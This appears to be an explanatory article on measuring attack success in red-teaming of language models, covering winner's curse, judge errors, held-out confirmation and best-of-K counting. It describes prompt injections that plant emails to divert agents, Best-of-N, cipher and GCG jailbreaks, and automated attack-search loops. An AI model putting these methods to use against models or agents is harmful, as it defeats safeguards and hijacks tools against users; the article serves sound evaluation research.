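# Separating discovery from confirmation in adversarial testing of language models

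## What is the difference between finding an attack and confirming it?

Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. Red teams working on language models test whether a model will write things its developer wants it to refuse, or take actions its user never asked for. AI companies, government institutes and university groups all do this, some by hand and some with programs that write and try out candidate inputs. They usually report their results as a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of test cases on which the attack succeeded, according to some judge and some rule for counting attempts. Often that percentage comes from the same cases the search used, so it describes only how the search went. Finding out whether the attack works elsewhere takes a separate test on fresh material, called a confirmation test.

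The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injections target agents, which are language models that act through tools, such as email or a browser, over several steps. The attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, and these divert the agent from its user's task. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two by whose wishes the attack defeats: the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in an injection.

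Injection is possible because an agent receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the inbox as one stream of text. In its *Technical Blog* on agent hijacking (2025), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, attributes the weakness to this lack of separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built a harmless version of the problem as a public contest. A simulated user asks an email assistant to summarise the two most recent messages in an inbox, one of which a contestant has written. The contestant wins if the assistant sends an email with the text "confirmation" to a particular address. A real attacker could use the same method to cause harm. In a demonstration in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection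 attacks* (2025), a user asks a browser agent for an out-of-office reply, and the agent comes across a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the CEO.

The target model is the model under attack, here the one inside the email assistant. The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. In the contest, the judge was a program that checked whether the planted email had reached the model, no defence had flagged it, and the assistant had called its email tool with the right address and text. The organisers scored 461,640 attempts from 839 participants this way.

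Other judges rely partly on a language model. In the benchmark *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a program inspects the agent's tool calls and sent emails. Where the outcome is free text, the program extracts the relevant field, asks a language model a yes-or-no question about it three times, and takes the majority answer. A jailbreak may produce no tool call to inspect, only text that may or may not be harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated judges on the same set of responses from two models and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, 23 did not define harm.

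### How a search shapes its winner

Nasr and colleagues describe human red teamers and the various kinds of attack software as running versions of one loop, in which they propose a candidate, score it, keep what works and use it to propose the next. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran such a loop against agents that handle simulated email, bank accounts, travel bookings and team chat.

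In their most successful version, one language model, the attacker, writes several candidate messages. The target agent receives each candidate while working on a user's task. A third model then grades the agent's first response from 1 to 10 for how intent the agent seemed on following the planted instruction. The program keeps at most the eight best candidates. The attacker sees the grades, the agent's replies and any tool calls, and writes three variations on each remaining candidate. The process repeats for up to five rounds, stopping early if the average grade passes a set threshold.

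The winning message depends on everything used to select it, including the target model and the test cases. Messages that claimed authority over the agent often worked at the first attempt on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but largely failed on GPT-5. In the single-task version of the experiment, the attacker knows the exact task and the state of the inbox, and can write a message for that inbox alone.

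The grading model, or judge, gives credit for partial progress because a search learns faster from a ten-point scale than from a yes or no. As a result, it passes many attacks that don't work. Hofer and colleagues compared its verdicts on Qwen3-4B with those of a program that checked what the agent had done, and found that only 52.3% of the attacks the judge had marked successful had worked. Many of the others failed during execution, after a promising first response.

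Luck also affects which messages are selected, since a model can answer the same input differently on different runs. A mediocre message may be selected because it happened to get a good run. This is one source of the winner's curse, where whatever is chosen for scoring highest tends to have a measured score above its true average.

### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) provides a compact notation for this. A method for making jailbreaks takes in a system L₀, a set of prompts D₀ and a judge J₀, and produces one or more transformations τ, each of which turns a plain request P into an attacking one, τ(P). The evaluation afterwards uses a target system L, prompts D and a judge J. For the email assistant, D would be a set of user tasks and inboxes paired with the attacker's goals. L also covers the model's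 settings, such as its standing instructions and how random its answers are.

L, D and J can be the same as L₀, D₀ and J₀. If all three are, and the score comes from the same runs that guided the search, the result is discovery-time success. Held-out success is measured on material that wasn't used to find or choose the attack. Many published numbers fall between the two. In their single-task experiments, Hofer and colleagues ran each winning message six more times on the same model and task, and replaced the grading model with the program that checks the agent's actions, so only the samples and the judge were new. For their universal attacks (one text meant to work across many tasks), they searched on 18 combinations of user task and attacker's goal, and excluded the travel bookings from the search.

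With n test prompts, and a judge that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score is simple arithmetic:

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ)

Few readers care about those n prompts for their own sake. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the situation to a drug trial in which 65% of patients survive three years on the new treatment and 40% on the old one. The figures are facts about the people in the trial, but doctors want to know about future patients, and for them the trial offers only an estimate. Statisticians call the quantity behind an estimate the estimand. For a single attempt per request it would be

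α = the probability that s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1, for a request P drawn from 𝒟

where 𝒟 is the whole population of requests that matter, and s is the true standard of success, the verdict a perfect judge would give. Until somebody says what 𝒟 and s are, and how many attempts count as one try, there is no saying whether an ASR is too high or too low. A team that sends fifty messages to one inbox and gets through once can report a success rate of 2%, or of 100%, depending on the counting rule.

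NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation (2026) discusses the same problem in ordinary benchmarks. A score can estimate a model's accuracy on a fixed list of questions or on all similar questions. The second estimate needs a wider margin of error because the list is only a sample of those questions. Attack searches add a problem that a wider margin does not fix. The usual calculation assumes that the test prompts are an unbiased sample, but if D is the same as D₀, the attack has already been fitted to them.

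An imperfect judge also shifts the estimate. If it correctly labels a fraction TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a fraction FPR of the failures as successes, the expected ASR is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which exactly half of all attacks succeed on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The expected ASRs are 60% and 46%. The first is too high because most of the judge's errors on that system are failures counted as successes, and the second is too low because most are missed successes.

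The second term of the formula dominates when attacks rarely work. This probably explains why only 29.4% of the successes that Hofer and colleagues' grading model reported against GPT-5 were real, even though 85.9% of its verdicts on GPT-5 were correct, compared with 53.1% on Qwen3-4B.

### Four claims and what each test needs

Statisticians distinguish exploratory research, which looks for patterns and forms hypotheses, from confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis formed beforehand. According to *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025), the two need different designs, so repeating an exploratory study does not make it confirmatory. *Position* (2024), a critique of machine learning's methods, argues that most empirical work in the field is exploratory but presented as confirmatory, and that trying out variants of a method largely invalidates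 the statistical tests that follow. A search for attacks consists almost entirely of trying out variants, so tests run after one may have the same problem.

How much new evidence a confirmation test needs depends on the claim. The claim may be that an attack worked once, that it works repeatedly on the same case, or that it works on new cases. It may also be a comparison between two attacks or two models.

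| Claim | Samples | Requests or tasks | Target model | Judge | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack worked once | The recorded run is enough | Same | Same | A second check of the record | Date and model version on record |
| It works repeatedly | New | Same | Same | The final success rule, not the search score | Same model version throughout |
| It works on new cases | New | New | Same, or new if the claim extends to other models | One that did not guide the search | After the search has ended |
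| One attack beats another | New, equally many for each | New to both attacks | Same for both | Error rates checked for each attack | Same period |
| One model resists better than another | New, equally many for each | New, and the same for both | Neither guided the search, or both faced an equal search | Error rates checked on each model | Same period |

A log and a sound judge are enough to show that an attack has worked at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful injection against each of 13 leading models, and for some security purposes one is enough. The full account of that competition, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), counts 8,648 successes in more than 271,000 attempts, or about 3%. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and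 the attack met a test of concealment. The 3% pools everything the 464 participants sent in, including failed drafts, so it is not the success rate of any particular attack, and the best messages may well succeed much more often when someone runs them again.

Confirming an attack requires running it again. The counting rule has to be explicit, because the success rate on a single attempt and the chance of at least one success in K attempts are different quantities. In CAISI's tests, the average success rate over five attack goals rose from 57% to 80% when each attack got 25 attempts.

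Testing the third claim requires cases that were not used in the search. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a random subset of user tasks in a simulated office, and then scored the attacks on the remaining tasks. The strongest older attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. Because the scoring tasks were kept separate, a good fit to the practice tasks alone cannot explain the 81%. The model and the office were the same throughout, so the figure measures success only on new tasks of a similar kind.

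The date belongs in the table because the models being tested change. OpenAI trains its browser agent against attacks found by its automated attacker, and has already released one version retrained this way to all users. A success rate measured before that update applies only to the earlier version, which those users no longer have.

Comparing models requires the most careful testing. If an attack is found by searching on model X and then tested on both X and Y, X will tend to look weaker simply because the attack was fitted to it. A competition avoids this by letting people attack every model directly, but each model then faces a different set of attempts. The success rates in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least, therefore depend partly on who attacked each model and how hard they tried. The organisers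 also replayed successful attacks on other models, which is closer to a like-for-like test.

Running the same attack on two models doesn't reliably show which is more vulnerable if the judge makes different errors on each. When Wan and colleagues attacked Llama-2 and Llama-3 with the same method, the success rates were 3.5% and 7.7% according to OpenAI's moderation classifier. According to a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, the order was reversed, at 4.4% and 1.9%, though that gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses by hand and found hardly any difference, 4.2% against 5.0%. The moderation classifier had mostly flagged refusals by Llama-3 that mentioned bombs or other weapons. The HarmBench classifier had missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 real failures, nearly all of them fake news or fake reviews.

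## Why does an attack look stronger on the cases where it was found?

An attack's score in the search that found it can be too high for several reasons. The attack may have been lucky, or it may suit the cases, target model or judge used in the search better than it suits others. The researchers may also have picked the settings and counting rules that gave the highest score. Running the attack again on the same cases corrects only for some of the luck, so each cause needs its own re-test.

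### Luck among equal candidates

Imagine that a red team writes 100 candidate attacks, each with a 20% chance of success on any case. The team tries every candidate on 20 cases and keeps the one with the most successes. A candidate succeeds 4 times on average. Any given candidate has about a 1% chance of succeeding 9 or more times, but the chance that at least one of the 100 will is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

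To get the winner's expected score, repeat this step for every possible count. Let F(k) be the probability that one candidate succeeds at most k times. All 100 stay at or below k with probability F(k)¹⁰⁰, so the best one gets past k with probability 1 − F(k)¹⁰⁰. The sum of these probabilities is the winner's expected number of successes:

E[best] = Σ (1 − F(k)¹⁰⁰), for k from 0 to 19, ≈ 8.9

That is about 44% of the 20 cases, for an attack whose true rate is 20%. The same sum for other sizes of search gives these expected scores for the winner, still with a true rate of 20% for every candidate:

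| Candidates | 20 cases each | 50 cases each | 200 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 29% | 24% |
| 100 | 44% | 35% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 40% | 30% |

Extra cases lower the winner's score faster than extra candidates raise it. Starting from 100 candidates and 20 cases, testing ten times as many candidates raises the winner's score by 8 points, while using ten times as many cases lowers it by 17. The noise in one candidate's score has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / n), which is 8.9 points for 20 cases and 2.8 for 200. The number of candidates only affects how many standard deviations the luckiest one scores above its true rate, which grows slowly as candidates are added.

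*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. Suppose a company compares three projects that are all worth zero, using estimates that are right on average but have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so the company should expect the project it picks to fall short of its estimate by that amount. Picking the highest estimate creates this bias, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own.

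### When some candidates really are better

In a real search the candidates differ, so a high score reflects some mixture of quality and luck. A short derivation gives the proportions. Call a candidate's true success rate p and its measured rate m = p + e, where e is the luck, which averages zero and is unrelated to p. The best straight-line prediction of p from m has a slope equal to the covariance of p and m divided by the variance of m. Since e is unrelated to p, the covariance is just the variance of p, and the variance of m is the variance of p plus the variance of e. So:

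expected true rate = mean + λ × (measured rate − mean)

λ = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

The mean in this formula is the average true rate of all the candidates. The formula is exact if quality and luck both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and otherwise it is the best linear approximation. Statisticians call the correction shrinkage because it pulls every score towards the mean.

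Suppose the candidate attacks have an average success rate of 20%, their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each is tested on 20 cases. The true variance is 0.1² = 0.01 and the noise variance is about 0.2 × 0.8 / 20 = 0.008, so λ is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.008), or about 0.56. A candidate that succeeded on 50% of its cases then has an expected true rate of 20 + 0.56 × 30, or about 37%. If it had succeeded on 50% of 200 cases, λ would be about 0.93 and the expected true rate would be about 48%.

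The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects the size of the correction. A larger search produces a higher winning score, which is further from the mean, and the formula removes the same proportion of that larger distance. With 100 candidates from this population, the winner would measure about 54% on average and have a true rate of about 39%. The measured score would be about 15 points too high, but the winner's true rate would still be nearly twice the average candidate's.

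If every candidate is tested on the same number of cases, shrinkage changes the scores but not their order. Automated searches often drop weak candidates early and test the rest on more cases, so shrinkage can change the order too. For example, a candidate with 3 successes in 5 cases has a measured success rate of 60%, and one with 36 in 80 has a rate of 45%, but in the population above, the formula estimates their true rates at about 30% and 41%.

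To use the formula, a team needs the mean and the true variance, both of which it can estimate from the search. It estimates the mean by averaging all the candidates' scores, and the true variance by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of those scores. This only works if the team kept the scores of the failed candidates as well as the winning one.

### How well the arithmetic predicts real searches

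Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this kind of reasoning on language models that improve their own instructions. Their loop is built like an attack search, though they didn't study attacks. A model writes four new versions of its current instruction, a program scores each on a small set of tasks, and the best one replaces the current version if it scores higher.

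Their main result gives the expected overstatement for the best of K candidates in one round:

overstatement = (1 − h) × κ × √(s² + e²), where h = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s² is the variance of the candidates' true effects, e² is the variance of the noise that differs between candidates, and κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. The factor h plays the same role as λ above, except that it leaves out noise the candidates share. All the candidates in a round face the same tasks, so if those tasks happen to be easy, every score rises together and the winner doesn't change. In their experiments, e² was roughly half of the total noise variance.

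The result assumes normal distributions, independently drawn candidates, and a fresh set of tasks for every round. Hu and Tang tested it on candidates they had already scored on 600 tasks. They chose winners using some of the tasks and measured the winners' real advantage on the rest. Across nine combinations of model and task, with 8 to 256 selection tasks, the formula predicted the ratio of real to measured advantage with an average error of 0.064. With 16 selection tasks, the winner's real advantage over its rivals was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage.

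They then ran complete loops under a plan written in advance. Like most such systems, these loops reused one set of tasks in every round. With 16 tasks, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 held-out tasks, and with 256 tasks the gap was 1 to 5 points. When the job was to sort bank customers' questions by topic, the 16-task loops raised their own score by 12.5 points without improving held-out accuracy.

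The formula assumes a fresh set of tasks, so it is only a rough guide after the first round, when tasks are reused. In the first round with 16 tasks, replacements overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average, against a predicted 9.0, though the prediction was off by as much as 6 points in individual settings. Later replacements overstated their gains by less than the formula predicted. Hu and Tang suggest this is because a version that won partly by luck has an inflated score, which is harder for the next lucky candidate to beat. The overall score still drifted upwards over the rounds.

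The bias also appears outside their loop. GEPA, a published program for improving prompts, gained 18.8 points on the banking questions when it selected on 16 tasks, but the held-out gain was 1.2 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also found that winners' scores were consistently biased upward across 11 open models when the search reused benchmark items.

The exact sizes may not carry over to attacks, because these tasks had fixed right answers, while many attack searches score free text from a target that answers differently each time. According to Hu and Tang, such extra randomness should make the winner's curse larger, all else being equal.

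### Fit to the search cases

The example with 100 equal candidates did not specify where the luck comes from. Each candidate might have a 20% chance of working on any case each time it runs. Re-running the winner on the same 20 cases would then give about 20%, and the problem would be obvious. Alternatively, each candidate might always work on one fifth of all possible cases and never on the rest. The winner would then be the candidate that happened to work on the most search cases. It would also score about 44%, but it would get exactly the same score on every re-run, and its score would fall to about 20% only on new cases.

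Real attacks lie between these extremes. A search can also tailor an attack to the case it is tested on, as in Hofer and colleagues' single-task experiments, as well as pick out a lucky match. A message that works because it mentions a real meeting in one inbox is a real success and will probably keep working there, but it is little evidence that the attack would work on inboxes without that meeting.

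A judge can also be tuned to a few cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who adjusted a judge's prompt until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a subset of 15 code repositories. On the full set of 54, the same prompt agreed on 51.9%. The full set presumably includes the 15 tuning cases, and if their verdicts didn't change, agreement on the other 39 was only about 41%. Some of the original 80% may have been luck, since the subset was so small. Re-running the judge on the same 15 could not have shown how much was luck and how much was real fit to those repositories.

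### Fit to one model or one judge

A search that scores candidates on one model also selects for that model's peculiarities. For example, attack messages that claimed authority worked on Qwen3-4B but largely failed on GPT-5.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, measured a similar dependence in ordinary research. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on questions where there was nothing to find, such as how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. When a combination produced a false finding on one model, about 73% of the time it did not produce one on the next model to come out. They then registered their plan publicly and waited for the next eligible model, on which six of seven false findings disappeared.

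Some of those findings probably came from luck rather than from fitting to a model. In the second task, the model had to say which of two days' meals had fewer calories. The second day was the right answer in about half of the pairs, and a rate of 53% was enough to count as a false finding. Coin tosses for the 100 pairs would reach 53% nearly a third of the time.

A search can also select for the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly counts certain harmless answers as successful attacks, a search that keeps whatever the judge counts as a success will tend to collect them. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction based on human labels. That attack generates up to 10,000 responses per request and keeps the one the judge rates most harmful, so the judge has many chances to rate a harmless response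 as harmful.

High average accuracy gives little protection against this problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that a statistical model that predicts the results of decisions can fit past data very well and still be badly wrong about rare inputs. An optimiser that maximises the prediction will select exactly those inputs. A judge that does well on typical responses could also be badly wrong about the unusual ones that a search produces.

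Changing the judge between search and scoring may not help much if the two judges are alike. When Chouldechova and colleagues picked responses with a separate scoring model instead of the final judge, the success rate fell only modestly. But the separate model had the same kind of training as the judge, on different examples from the same source, so the two may well have shared many errors.

### The researchers' own choices

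Researchers also search, often without thinking of it that way, when they try several prompts, adjust the target's settings, drop cases that look faulty or decide when they have enough data. If they make these choices after seeing results, each alternative they try is in effect another candidate. Ten attacks tried under ten settings make 100 candidates, and if the results are independent, the winner scores 44% instead of 34%, as the table above shows. A reader who hears only about ten attacks and one setting can't tell that the winner was chosen from 100 candidates.

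Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to make estimates close to a number one has just seen. The versions differed in the model, the prompt, the treatment of outliers and other details. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Running an extra version takes seconds and costs pennies, and readers of the published paper can't tell if unreported versions were run.

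Exclusions and stopping points can each inflate the measured success rate, even when a team tests only one attack. If the attack succeeds on 9 of 20 cases and the team discards two of the failures as malformed, the rate rises from 45% to 50%. If the team discards nothing but checks the rate after 10 cases and again after 20, then reports the higher of the two, an attack with a true rate of 20% will have an average reported rate of about 23.5%.

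Choosing the settings can have a far larger effect. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested a jailbreak that teaches the target a cipher and then sends the request in that cipher. They tried 36 settings on the same 100 requests. On the open model Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 81% of requests, while the average over all settings was 16%. The best setting left all 26 letters of the alphabet unchanged, so it didn't encode the requests at all.

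Luck can't account for a gap that size, since the noise on 100 requests is only about 4 points. A fresh test of the winning setting would probably come out close to 81% again. But readers would take 81% as a measure of how well the cipher attack works, when it describes only the winning setting. The figure could also mislead a defender, because it understates what a patient attacker could do by trying several settings. Every one of the 100 requests got through under at least one of them.

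Comparisons between attacks also depend on how many attempts each attack gets. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that an attack that rewrites requests beat one that wraps them in a fictional story by 32 points on the model Vicuna. The rewriting attack had up to 25 responses per request, while the story attack had one. When both had at most five responses per request, and the rewriting attack ran one search instead of five, the rewriting attack lost by 50 points.

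All of this can happen without bad faith. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers audited their own ranking of eight model variants and found four further results that depended on choices they had not documented, including how long to wait before counting a slow model as unavailable.

### Splitting up the drop

A series of re-tests can separate these causes, as long as each one changes a single thing. The figures below are invented.

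| Test | Success rate | Drop in points | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 55% | | |
| Recount of the full log, with no exclusions and the planned stopping point | 50% | 5 | Choices about what to count |
| New runs on the same cases | 42% | 8 | Luck in individual runs |
| New cases from the same source | 30% | 12 | Fit to the search cases, including lucky matches |
| The same responses, scored by careful human judges | 24% | 6 | Judge errors in the attack's favour |
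| A different target model, with the same cases and human judges | 15% | 9 | Fit to the original model |

The drops add up to the full 40 points because each test starts from the previous test's result, but their sizes can depend on the order of the tests. For example, if a judge makes most of its mistakes on the original search cases, a team that brought in the human judges first would see a larger drop from judging and a smaller one from new cases.

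The recount needs a complete log but no new runs. It can't undo a choice among prompts or settings. Those choices added candidates to the search, so their effect appears later in the series, as luck or as fit.

One new run per case is usually too few. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, estimate each attack's success rate by repeating it many times against a target, with a new random seed each time.

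The new cases have to come from the same source as the old ones, because otherwise a drop might only mean that the new cases are harder. There also have to be enough of them. A rate of 30% measured on 20 cases has a standard error of 10 points, almost as large as the 12-point drop itself. The team should re-test only the attack it has already chosen. If it re-tests ten finalists on 20 new cases and reports the best, the winner's curse applies again, and the best of ten attacks with a true rate of 20% will still score about 34%.

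Nguyen and colleagues point out that a fair comparison of the two judges means giving both the same saved responses. New responses would mix the judge's errors with new random variation.

The last drop in the table is an error only if somebody claimed that the attack works on other models. For a claim about the original model alone, the right figure is 24%.

### When little or no drop is likely

If a team writes one attack, sets the rules in advance and tests it once, there is no winner's curse because nothing was selected. The bias is also small when a team compares a few attacks on many cases. If five attacks each have a true success rate of 20% and each is tested on 500 cases, the highest score will be about 2 points too high on average.

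The expected disappointment is also small when one option is clearly better than the others. In a correction to their 2006 paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) show that with three options it is 0.85 standard deviations of noise when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. The 2006 paper gave the middle figure as 0.22, so the disappointment shrinks more slowly than first reported. For attacks with success rates near 20%, tested on 20 cases, three standard deviations is about 27 percentage points, and few winning attacks will lead their closest rivals by that much.

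The effect can be small when there are many cases. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied a public ranking of 173 language models on 500 programming tasks and estimated that the top score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. If all 173 models had been equally good, with independent luck, the excess would have been nearly 5 points. The estimated excess was probably smaller because only a few models were close to the top and because they tended to solve the same tasks. Keeping the tasks secret would not have removed it, since secrecy prevents tuning but does not reduce sampling luck.

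In such situations a correction can do more harm than good, because it adds noise. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared several corrections in simulated experiments and found that the uncorrected score had the least bias when the true differences were large.

Even with a large search and plenty of cases, an attack may still be fitted to the cases where it was found. How much its success rate then drops on new cases depends mostly on how the attack works. An attack that exploits something all the cases share, such as an agent's tendency to treat any text it reads as an instruction, works almost as well on new ones. This may be why the strongest new attack in the tests by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute still succeeded 81% of the time on tasks kept out of the search.

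The breadth of the search also seems to matter. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that a model trained to write attacks for one goal, with one automatic detector as the judge, often learned simple attacks that exploited the detector. The paper found no significant exploitation of the judge when training covered many goals, each with its own written scoring guide. This broader training also improved the model's attacks on goals outside the training set, even when detectors replaced the scoring guides.

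## Does an attack that worked once work again on the same case?

An attack that worked once often fails when repeated, even if the model, the request and the attack text stay the same. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) introduced an attack that makes small random changes to a harmful request, such as changing its capitalization, and sends one version after another until a classifier flags a harmful response. The researchers then sent each of a set of successful versions to the same model another 100 times. On average, the attacks worked on only 30% of the repeats for text requests, 25% for requests shown as images and 15% for spoken requests.

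This is the winner's curse with one trial per candidate. The search kept a version as soon as it succeeded, so every version it kept had a measured success rate of 100% from a single trial.

Most of the randomness comes from the way language models write. At each step, the model computes a probability for every next word or word fragment and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely option. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, so the same input should always give the same output, but rounding errors and the way providers spread work over many machines can still change it. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at temperature 0. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time on Claude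 Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Lowering the temperature to 0 made the successful versions in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* only slightly more repeatable on average. On Claude Sonnet, for example, the average rate at which they worked again rose from 46% to 52%. The distribution changed more, because each version tended to work either nearly every time or almost never at temperature 0.

Models also respond inconsistently to plain harmful requests with no attack. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 such requests to four small open models, 20 times each across four temperatures. A judge classified every response as refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got responses in more than one category. Even at temperature 0, 5% to 12% did, though some of that variation came from the judge's own inconsistency. Responses to requests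 for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. For 89% of those requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 verdicts agreed, while no request about self-harm had so little agreement.

Overall scores can stay the same even when individual results change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found that randomness moved the success rates in one jailbreak benchmark by 1 to 3 points at most. That randomness came mainly from models hosted by outside providers, so this was a narrower test than Larsen's, which covered a range of temperatures. Re-running an attack can show whether it first worked by luck only if the model hasn't changed since. In the same benchmark, the success rate of saved attacks on OpenAI's GPT models later fell to about 5%, probably because OpenAI had patched the models.

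### One attempt or many

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds on a given request. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is:

best-of-K success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

The chance that every one of K attempts succeeds is p^K. The two quantities move away from p very quickly, in opposite directions:

| Success on one attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one in 50 | At least one in 392 | Success on all 10 |
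|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% | nearly 0 |
| 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% | nearly 100% | nearly 0 |
| 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 0.1% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 34.9% |

The number 392 comes from a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, which Chouldechova and colleagues re-analysed. One attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings, such as temperature. The other, called GCG, uses the model's internal calculations to search for a string of characters to add to the request. The reported success rates were 0.89 for the varied settings and 0.31 for GCG.

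The attack that varied the settings drew 8 responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG ran for 500 steps, and the model then gave one response to the final string. So the first attack's success rate of 0.89 is roughly a best-of-392 rate, while GCG's 0.31 is a one-shot rate. A request that the model complies with 1% of the time would nearly always count as a success under the first attack but rarely under GCG. The comparison therefore can't show which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 attempts, using strings from different steps of its search.

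They then checked whether the sampling settings mattered. On the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, they drew 49 responses per request at every setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above it, and over 49 attempts a small chance per attempt becomes a large chance of at least one success.

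For the same reason, a jailbreak may look stronger than plain requests only because it was tried more times. One large study gave 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request but sent each plain request only once. On Llama 2 7B, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to that model 50 times each, at temperature 2.0, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 88%, and many of the others scored under 60%.

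The 83% needs some discounting because the two studies used different judges and many of the 160 requests were not very harmful. Some asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one of the ten about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's rules. But Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect with 50 requests, mostly for things like bombs, malware and fraud. When Llama 2 7B answered each request once, none of their three judges counted any successes. When it answered each one 100 times at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, the strictest judge counted a success on 50% of the requests, and an informal reading by hand gave about 42%.

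Plain repetition is much weaker against some other models. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, random changes to the text got GPT-4o to comply with 56% of requests within 500 attempts, 22 times the rate from sending the unchanged request 500 times. The same changes multiplied the success rate by 3.5 on Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro. Measuring how much an attack adds therefore requires a baseline with the same number of attempts, not just one.

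Which measure is more useful depends on the attacker. Someone typing into a chatbot can usually try again, so the best-of-K rate is closer to the real risk, but someone planting an email in an agent's inbox may have only one chance. Either way, both sides of a comparison need the same number of attempts, or the ranking can reverse, as it did between the rewriting and story attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

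### Why an average rate can't predict repeated attempts

The best-of-K formula holds for a single request with one value of p. Using the average p across many requests usually gives a figure that is too high.

*Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) applied the random changes from the Best-of-N attack to 159 harmful requests, 5,000 times each, and sent all 795,000 versions to the model Llama 3 8B. The judge counted 26,946 successes, or 3.4%. If every request had a 3.4% chance on each attempt, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed for about 97% of requests. But if about five requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the average would be the same, and 100 attempts would still succeed for only 3% of requests.

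Real requests lie somewhere in between. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes the spread with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a / (a + b). Averaging (1 − p)^K over this distribution gives:

best-of-K success = 1 − B(a, b + K) / B(a, b)

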